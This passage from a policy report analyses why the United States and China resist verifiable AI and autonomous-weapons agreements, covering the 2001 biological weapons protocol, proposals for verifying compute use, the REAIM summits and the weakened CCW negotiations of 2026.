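| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, 3 with agreements | 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used by both militaries and civilians and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They include cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space weapons since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Of these, only biological weapons have a treaty, and it has no verification system. Space weapons were a problem because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing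 information.

Military and civilian uses of nuclear and chemical technology are also hard to tell apart, but states accepted intrusive inspections of both technologies. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because armed forces use these technologies for only a few purposes, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's military.

The study classifies 23 of its 29 episodes as strong support for its theory and none as evidence against it. That is a little generous, because motor vehicles count as strong support on the grounds that no agreement exists, while hypersonic missiles, which also have no agreement, count as neutral. The study is more convincing as an explanation of why verification problems differ than as a way to forecast treaties.

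AI was not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that only improves other weapons. In their conclusion, they predicted that attempts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They expected military AI to look just like civilian AI from the outside, and to be so widely used that states would refuse to show each other how it worked. Their prediction seems right for some kinds of AI limit but too pessimistic for others.

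The number of advanced chips in a country is probably the easiest limit to verify. A ceiling on that number covers civilian and military use alike, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. The chips are small, but large clusters are easier to detect because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. However, the ceiling restricts the whole economy, a drawback Coe and Vaynman also saw with limits on mechanised vehicles. A rival could also use an accurate register to learn how much compute the country has and which sites to attack in a war.

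Limits on large training runs are harder to verify. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers, and the owner can switch between the two with software. Inspectors need evidence from inside the data centre to tell which is happening. But the same machines hold the developer's methods, its customers' data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that store what the model has learned, so an inspection could expose them. Training therefore does badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's tests.

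A treaty could instead set rules for how models behave, for example that they must refuse to help build a biological weapon. Inspectors can test this directly, but the results apply only to the model they receive, and the owner can retrain it or use another one. Testing also reveals the model's weaknesses to a rival. That exposure matters less for the open models China has been promoting, since anyone can already download and test them, but it remains a problem for models that a developer or an army keeps private.

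Human control of a weapon may be the hardest limit to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step after inspectors leave. Inspectors who read the software would learn how the weapon chooses targets and therefore how to fool it. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

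Vaynman and Volpe suggested restricting what states do with technologies like AI instead of what they possess, because the effects of an action are easier to observe. But under such limits, other states could respond only after the harm was done. With autonomous weapons, they might not detect a violation even then, since they couldn't tell from the wreckage whether a person had approved the strike.

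### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The United States has rejected an inspection system on similar grounds before. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Its parties spent more than six years in Geneva negotiating a protocol to add some. In March 2001 the chair of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise of about 210 pages. It would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits, and face investigations if others suspected them. The draft limited the number of visits and exempted many large drug companies from some of them for the first few years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*.

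On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft biological weapons protocol, even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gave several reasons, mainly that the protocol would not detect cheating. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. Chemical weapons had been easier to monitor because their ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Biological inspectors would see only a sample of a sample of facilities, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

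Mahley also said that visits would endanger secrets. The United States had the most to lose because it had the largest declared biological defence programme, and visitors might work out a company's trade secrets from the layout of its production line. Two of his objections had little to do with verification. He said that parts of the text would make it hard to get the Senate's consent, and that some countries wanted to use the protocol to get rid of export controls.

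Coe and Vaynman assume that enough inspection will always expose cheating, but Mahley said that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful or complete information. If they were right, no level of transparency would have been enough for an agreement.

Other governments disagreed, as Rissanen (2001) described in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*. Australia said that the protocol would make cheating harder and had adequate safeguards for secrets. Brazil pointed out that no treaty is foolproof. Their case is supported by the fact that even a modest chance of detection can deter a government that cares about the future. But this argument fails if the chance is close to zero, as Mahley thought it was.

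China raised its own objections to the text before the United States rejected it. In the spring session, according to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001), China called the draft "one-sided" on visits, investigations, the facilities countries must declare and technology transfers. China, Iran, Pakistan and a few others wanted to return to an older draft that still had about 1,400 sets of brackets around disputed wording. About forty countries preferred Tóth's version.

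China did not comment on Mahley's statement until the last day of the summer session, when it said that "the position of one country" had made negotiations impossible. In November it called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable", the Acronym Institute reported. In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China regretted the failure of the talks and now considers a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance. It does not mention China's objections of 2001. Because Washington refused first, nobody found out whether Beijing would have accepted the visits.

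The other countries could have gone ahead without the United States but chose not to. Rissanen reported that diplomats saw little point in a protocol that did not cover the world's largest biotechnology industry, and that they expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did. In December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the discussions since 2001 as largely stagnant and noted that some experts increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible. Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention, one "that everyone can trust", according to a transcript in The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded that a working group was still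 reviewing draft paragraphs on compliance and verification in February 2026.

Frontier AI has resembled chemistry more than biology in one way that helps verification, because training the largest models has required a fairly small number of recognisable sites. Smaller models are more like biology. A treaty that tried to cover every computer capable of useful military AI work would face Mahley's problem, because the list would be too long and never up to date.

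### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Researchers have recently looked for technical ways to catch violations while revealing less. Many of these schemes depend on knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track and inspect GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI. It describes agreements under which inspectors would have to account for all compute above a threshold, the amount beyond which a violation becomes possible.

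A chip register could show that chips were missing, but not how the rest were being used. Registering new chips as they leave the factory would be much easier than registering those already in use. The American government's worry that chips sent to South-East Asia end up elsewhere suggests that existing records have gaps. The survey covers only AI accelerators, not consumer GPUs, and it doesn't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which Washington and Beijing would be most likely to fight over.

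Inspections of data centres need less new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggested using cameras to show whether anyone had moved or tampered with chips, and checking each building against its declared design to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. Whistleblowers and suppliers of specialised equipment could help reveal undeclared sites.

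This approach is the closest to being ready, but it exposes the most secrets because it puts foreigners inside the buildings. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which weakens the approach because small clusters are harder to find than one big one. Baker and colleagues thought that whistleblowers and records of who had held each chip could still work in that case. Whistleblowers would probably be less useful in China, where exposing a secret state project is more dangerous, so a system that relied on them would not apply equally to the two countries.

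Other researchers want to build the monitoring into the chips. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In principle, it could confirm that a computing job followed the rules without showing the inspector the model or the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated this use as still needing research and development, though some of Nvidia's AI chips already have the basic feature. Even if it worked, both sides would have to trust the processor, and China has obvious reasons not to trust one designed in the United States.

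*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor a cluster of AI chips without a special chip that both countries trust. Equipment at the cable connecting the cluster to the outside world would record evidence of all traffic in and out. Someone would still have to work out from that evidence whether the cluster did the work that was declared and whether the agreement allowed it.

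The electricity a chip draws is another clue to what it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) measured the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran finished ones and did unrelated work. Some of the training was hidden in periods declared as ordinary service to customers, as a cheating developer would do. Measuring current doesn't require access to the code, so it should reveal less than an inspector would. But the tests used purpose-built laboratory equipment, and a government would want to see the method work across thousands of chips whose owner was trying to evade detection.

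Inspectors could also make cheating easier to see by changing the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let a treaty body slow the connections between chips. Large training runs depend more on fast connections than running a finished model does, so the restriction would separate permitted from prohibited use. The draft also provides for on-site supervisors, comparing them to the government inspectors that American slaughterhouses must have to operate. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this would move AI out of the dead zone by making its uses easier to tell apart. But it would also make expensive chips less useful, and it assumes more foreign supervision than either government has shown any sign of accepting.

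Someone would have to run this equipment. Coe and Vaynman suggested a third party that reports only whether each state is complying and keeps the rest to itself. That would solve the problem if both sides trusted the third party not to leak, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives China good reason for doubt.

### Whether verification is the real obstacle

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that one should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before considering how to enforce an agreement. US and Chinese behaviour gives some support to this view.

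Fear of cheating is probably not the main reason the United States and China avoid binding AI commitments. If it were, they would favour promises that are easy to check, but they have made promises about human control of weapons, which are about the hardest to check. Both also stayed out of the non-binding A Coruña declaration, which would not have required them to reveal secrets to inspectors. Verifying AI limits was no harder in 2025 than in 2024, so the difficulty of verification can't explain the change in American policy.

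A government that expects to keep its word, and expects its rival not to, can reasonably refuse even a non-binding text. NIPP argued that Washington keeps honouring the "spirit" of agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, a text without verification is worse than a treaty with it. But the reasons Trump gave in September for rejecting cooperation had nothing to do with cheating.

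Verification is still a real obstacle to a strict limit on AI, such as a cap on training runs. Neither government could sensibly accept such a limit today without some way to detect violations in time, and the least intrusive methods are not ready. But the difficulty of verification is a poor explanation for the refusal of vague principles. Verification was also only one of the reasons Washington gave in 2001 for rejecting a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. China could criticise that rejection without having to say whether it would have let inspectors in.

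*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November and written jointly by Chinese and Western scholars, argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate. The two governments could test this easily by exchanging lists of their largest data centres. Each probably already knows where most of the other's are, so the lists would reveal few secrets. A government that refused even this exchange could hardly blame the intrusiveness of inspections.

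## How rules on military AI and autonomous weapons were weakened or refused

Since 2023, other governments have presented the United States and China with a series of texts on military AI, most of them not legally binding. Even so, almost every text was declined by at least one of the two, and American diplomats reportedly helped weaken another before accepting it.

### The three REAIM summits

According to RSIS, more than 50 countries endorsed the first REAIM document, from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending backed the closing document on the day, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total later reached 45.

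China almost certainly endorsed the Hague document and declined the Seoul one, as RSIS says. The 2026 Reuters report implies that China endorsed neither, because it says that around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. But the "blueprint" was the Seoul document alone, and Reuters reported from The Hague in 2023 that China had signed there.

In the Hague document, governments affirmed that humans remain responsible for what military AI does and encouraged one another to write national strategies. The Seoul document was more detailed, covering risk assessments, human control and confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The A Coruña document had 20 principles. Endorsers affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also supported thorough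 testing, operator training, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", a condition that let each government decide what information to withhold.

Support may have fallen because the text had become too specific. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Specificity can't be the whole explanation, because the Seoul document was more specific than the Hague one and had more endorsers. According to Geopolitechs' summary, Jin Liang of Beijing Daily argued that the principles were in fact too general to deal with risks such as misjudgement on the battlefield, and that there was little value in signing a text without binding force.

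Several delegates instead blamed worsening relations between the United States and its European allies, saying some countries hesitated to sign joint agreements while the alliance's future was uncertain. RSIS mentioned European worries that the United States might annex Greenland. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since none wanted to limit itself while its adversaries did not.

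The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official list of endorsers includes 22 of the European Union's 27 members. The missing five are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and have also left the treaty against anti-personnel mines, so they may have been afraid of restricting their own forces next to Russia. But Finland, which has a longer border with Russia than any of them, endorsed the document, as did Ukraine, which was fighting Russia at the time.

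A change of government explains the US refusal better than the wording of the A Coruña principles does. Most of those principles were already in the Political Declaration on military AI that the Biden administration launched in February 2023. Its endorsers promised to have lawyers review military AI, train the people using it, test it thoroughly, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaved unexpectedly. By 2026 Washington's priorities had changed. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites the vow in Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons, and a Pentagon memo on speeding up the use of AI, issued a month before the summit.

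The other explanation fits China better. China endorsed the vaguest of the three REAIM documents and declined the two more detailed ones. Three summits are weak evidence of a pattern, though, and Beijing may have objected to the forum as much as to the text. The head of its delegation in A Coruña called for the United Nations to play "its due role".

### Nuclear weapons and the General Assembly

Governments have been especially unwilling to address nuclear weapons in these texts. The first version of the American declaration said that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out. In September 2025 a commission of experts advising the REAIM summits recommended a legally binding agreement on the same point. The A Coruña document left out that recommendation, along with the commission's proposals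 for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts.

RSIS found the nuclear omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Consistent with that, these states did not support the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

The Trump administration has also objected to texts that ask for much less. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, whose main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva. The American delegation said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, Klare reported. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no.

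The meeting went ahead in 2026. Many participants warned that AI speeds up commanders' decisions and leaves them less time for judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The meeting was a discussion with no power to impose limits, so the American objection makes sense only as a worry about where such meetings might lead.

### The expert group in Geneva

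The talks most likely to produce a binding rule have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the CCW as a framework convention, adopted in 1980, with five protocols that each cover a category of weapon. The United States and China have both accepted the protocol that bans blinding lasers. A sixth protocol could ban autonomous weapons if no country objected.

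Human Rights Watch blamed the lack of progress in talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 mainly on the consensus rule, which lets any state block a decision. It said India, Israel, Russia and the United States had exploited the rule. Amnesty International UK reported that the previous review conference, in December 2021, also ended without an agreement to negotiate, notably because Russia and the United States opposed negotiations. Biden was president then, so American reluctance about a treaty on autonomous weapons began before the second Trump administration.

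In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts a more specific job. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let every government take part, whether it wanted to treat the elements as a first draft of a treaty or as guidelines.

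The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, March 2026) reported that the group hoped to agree on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations later.

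On 4 September, the last day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that objections from the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. The group adopted a report by consensus that day, but it was weaker than the draft.

*The Washington Post* later described what had happened in the room. It relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). American and Russian diplomats had three safeguards removed:

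- a requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably
- a reference to ethical considerations in the use of AI weapons
- a requirement that a human review targets selected by AI before an attack

According to a summary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and made changes faster than small delegations could follow. The loss of human review drew the most attention, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) led with it.

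Public statements a week later support much of this account. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying human control in practice. Switzerland also said that elements it considered central were missing. None of the three named the delegations responsible, so the claim that they were the American and Russian delegations rests mainly on the *Post*'s sources.

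In den Bosch told the meeting that the report still includes an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, an affirmation that the law of war applies to them, and a requirement for control and human judgement. States must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This overlaps with the dropped requirement of predictability but does less to ensure reliability, because a commander can understand a weapon well enough to know that it is unreliable.

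The American delegation praised the result as "a collective success" and was particularly pleased with the paragraphs on human judgement. A 2023 Pentagon directive contained provisions similar to some that the diplomats removed. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published one. American diplomats may have kept the paragraphs on human judgement general to avoid making promises abroad that the Pentagon was about to drop at home, though nobody can check this without the new directive.

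Russia and the United States probably had different motives. South Korea's East Asia Institute, quoted by 凤凰网, thought the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI had combined with Russia's distrust of Western-led norms. The institute also noted that both countries are nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts' report left the next step to the review conference in November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating for 25 days in 2027 and producing a draft protocol that year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable. Under this plan, states would negotiate for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons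 treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). By the morning the conference opened, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose binding negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

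Russia held up the first day of talks on autonomous weapons by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations got around this by meeting informally.

Midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, in a convention with 128 parties (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But a majority was not enough under the consensus rule, and the supporters spent the rest of the week making concessions. The table is based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

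| When | Wording under discussion | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028 | Treaty negotiations with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Every operative part in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | Apparently still a treaty, but with few new rules |
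| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | Only part of the result certain to be binding |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal status left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions | Legal status and content both left open |

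A protocol to the CCW binds the states that accept it, while an instrument can be almost anything, including a list of voluntary guidelines. Løvold reported that nobody seemed to know what one compromise, a "framework protocol", was, or how it would fit under a treaty that was already a framework.

Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group is to report back in 2028 on rules that could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement" but conceded to ABC News that some would see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the mandate "watered-down".

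The word "elaborate" may matter less than it seems, though the campaigners' disappointment is understandable. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. The loss of "protocol" was more serious, because including it would have given the experts a mandate to write something binding.

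### Who blocked what

Russia and the United States both opposed a treaty, but Russia did the visible blocking. It objected to the agenda on Monday, and at the end it reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, also attributes the week-long block on formal negotiations to Russia.

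The United States weakened the text mostly before the last few hours. Løvold described both countries as chipping away at it during the week, and Friday night's concessions were meant to get both to agree. By about 2:00, supporters had given up the guarantee of a binding result, which the United States had opposed in its working paper. There is no account of the United States rejecting the 2:00 version. It may have been ready to accept that wording, or it may have had no need to object while Russia was doing so.

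Even if Russia had dropped its objection, the United States could still have refused a binding protocol at the end of negotiations in 2028, because the 2:00 text kept the consensus rule and so gave every party another veto. Russia's last refusal therefore denied supporters a negotiating mandate, but probably not a treaty that the United States would have joined.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in opposing binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document", and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had endorsed the A Coruña document in February. They were willing to promise responsible use but not to make the promise enforceable, which was roughly the American position under Biden.

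### What China wants from the talks

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons on paper for longer than most large military powers. In April 2018 it told the CCW's expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing or producing them. A working paper it submitted that year listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- The weapon is lethal.
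- It operates without human intervention or control through the whole process.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five to be banned, almost none would be. An armed drone that finds and attacks targets alone would escape the ban if its operator could call it back. An army has little reason to build a weapon it can't stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support such a ban while limiting its own programmes very little. It would also have kept the option of building these weapons in case others did, because the ban left development free.

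More recently, China has emphasized timing. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the CCW is the most appropriate forum and that China supports negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but does not say what those conditions are. In 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, urged countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In a paper to the CCW's parties, China (2025) called stronger control of conventional arms an urgent task.

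China spoke only briefly at the preparatory meeting in September. It welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the convention, and hoped the conference would agree on a "mutually acceptable" mandate by consensus. At the same meeting, Austria and South Africa called for a mandate to negotiate, while China neither called for one nor rejected the idea. India was more openly cautious and asked for more time for deliberation.

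Politico did not list China among the states that resisted binding rules in November, and Løvold attributed the blocking to Russia and the United States, so China probably did not lead the opposition. But China could support "mutually acceptable" rules without having to define them, because Russia had made clear from the first day what it would not accept. China was in a similar position in 2001, when Washington rejected the biological weapons protocol before Beijing had to decide. A better test of China's support for binding rules would be whether it accepted a definition that covered weapons its own armed forces plan to use.

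### What the General Assembly votes measure

Campaigners often cite votes in the General Assembly as evidence that most of the world wants a treaty. The majority has been large since the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has hardly changed. In the First Committee, 164 countries supported that resolution, and 161 supported the next one in 2024. The 2025 resolution passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Løvold reported that another resolution got 163 votes on 29 October 2026.

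The American position changed much more than China's. China abstained in both 2023 and 2025, while the United States ended up voting against the 2025 resolution in the full Assembly. India and Russia were among the countries that voted no in 2023. Support barely fell after Washington changed sides, which suggests that few countries follow its lead on this question.

These resolutions also ask for little. The 2025 text urged the CCW's parties to finish the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiation", and Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that the text didn't call for a treaty. Support shrinks as the question gets more specific. The campaign counts about 130 countries that favour a binding instrument. At the November conference 98 said they favoured one, and in September just over 70 had been ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The figures aren't strictly comparable,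 because many UN members don't belong to the CCW. Even so, the 163 votes don't show that as many states would sign a treaty.

The American vote against the 2025 text is more informative because the text was mild. It encouraged talks in a forum where the United States already had a veto, and it did not impose a ban.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argues that no new treaty is needed because the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. In its November paper, as Edwards summarised it, the United States also argued that non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and update, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it. It added that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate by nature. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, so states that hold back "responsible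 innovation" would work against the CCW's humanitarian purpose.

Russia made a similar case in September. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, agreed that humans must keep control, and said each state should decide how.

Suppose an army sends out a drone that searches an area for an hour and attacks whatever its software recognises as a tank. The law of war requires the commander to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. But the law doesn't specify whether a person must look at each target first, how large the area may be, or how long the drone may search. One army could decide that testing the software beforehand is enough while another insists on human approval for each strike, and both could sincerely believe they were obeying the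 law.

In September, Austria responded to the American argument by warning that a variety of national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted specific bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Human Rights Watch has warned that such weapons could misidentify people and leave nobody accountable when an attack goes wrong.

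The American delegation partly conceded the point. It told the September meeting that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. The second question matters for AI because, after lawyers have approved a weapon, a software update can change how it chooses targets. Washington's position is therefore mainly that experts should clarify the law without a treaty, rather than that the law is already clear.

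That position is defensible, and detailed guidance that armies followed might do more good than a vague treaty they ignored. But the claim that non-binding rules are quicker looks weak here, because the expert group needed three years to agree on a non-binding text and the United States then asked for five more.

The argument about protecting civilians is also hard to reconcile with the changes made in September. A weapon that recognises a school and aborts its attack could save lives, but only if it does so reliably. If the *Post*'s account is right, American diplomats removed the requirement for reliability. They may have thought that no weapon could meet such a standard in war, but they could then have proposed a lower one.

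The claim that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate by nature is a good argument against banning all of them. It is less persuasive against prohibiting some and regulating the rest, as the UN secretary-general and many governments want to do.

### Leaving the CCW

Governments that want a treaty could write one elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute responded to the November conference with *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), whose full title adds "We must take the issue elsewhere". Campaigners made much the same case after the failure of 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that some thought the failure might be the best opportunity in years for effective action. But most governments went back to Geneva for another five years.

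There are two successful precedents for negotiating a weapons treaty outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed on landmine limits that many governments considered too weak, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They signed it in Ottawa in 1997. Ten years later, Norway led a similar process that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States and China joined neither treaty.

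The consensus rule did once help supporters of the cluster munitions ban. In 2011 the United States, backed by China and Russia, sought a CCW protocol that was less strict than the 2008 treaty banning the weapons. About 50 governments, many of them parties to that treaty, blocked the protocol because they feared it would make cluster munitions look legitimate again. Small states can block a weak protocol this way, but they still need every other state's consent to adopt a strong one.

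Both treaties achieved a lot without the major powers. Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of people killed or injured each year fell by more than half between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, but has since risen, largely because of new wars. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million munitions. The treaties also made the weapons harder to defend in public, and the United States restricted its use of landmines for years without joining the mine ban.

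The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. Swissinfo counted these withdrawals among the setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. A treaty that the major powers have not joined can keep its members for decades and then lose some when one of those powers threatens them.

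Autonomous weapons would be harder than landmines to control through a treaty and public disapproval. A government can count its mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, and deminers can identify mines that have been in the ground for years. Human control of a weapon is hard to verify, so the public would have less evidence of violations. Most of the countries developing the most advanced systems, including several that resisted binding rules in November, would also be outside the treaty.

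This is one reason that even supporters of a treaty have hesitated to leave the current forum. South Africa called in September for a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks to another forum would split them and deepen divisions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted rules had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared ending up with nothing. Panama was more impatient, saying in September that the expert group should meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat the last ten years of discussion.

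The General Assembly could open negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. China and the United States would probably stay out, since both want to keep the talks in the CCW, but neither could stop other countries from finishing a text. Each would then have to sign or refuse the treaty, a choice they have not yet faced because the CCW requires consensus.

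## The dispute over who should write civilian AI rules

Governments have more forums for discussing civilian AI than for discussing autonomous weapons. The United States and China have each led some of the efforts in these forums and opposed or stayed out of others. Their choices often seem to have depended as much on who ran the forum as on what the text required.

### How an institution can favour one side

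A government can want common rules but object to the body that would write them. For example, if an international organisation recommended that hospitals buy only AI models they can download and run on their own computers, this would protect patients' records, but it would also favour Chinese developers, whose leading models are mostly open, over American companies that sell access to closed ones. A recommendation that developers let outsiders test whether a model hides political information would probably favour the American companies.

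Membership and voting rules help decide which of these proposals wins. Each of the 193 countries in the UN General Assembly has one vote, and most resolutions need only a majority. The United States can easily lose there because the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, often works with China. Any country can apply to join the Council of Europe's AI convention, but a newcomer needs unanimous approval, as LexBlog explained, so one hostile member could keep China out.

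Many developing countries are mainly worried about getting access to AI at all, which requires computers, trained staff and models that work in their languages. UN documents call helping countries get these "capacity-building". A meeting devoted to it may be useful to those countries but leaves little time to discuss whether the largest training runs are safe.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What the result can do |
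|---|---|---|---|
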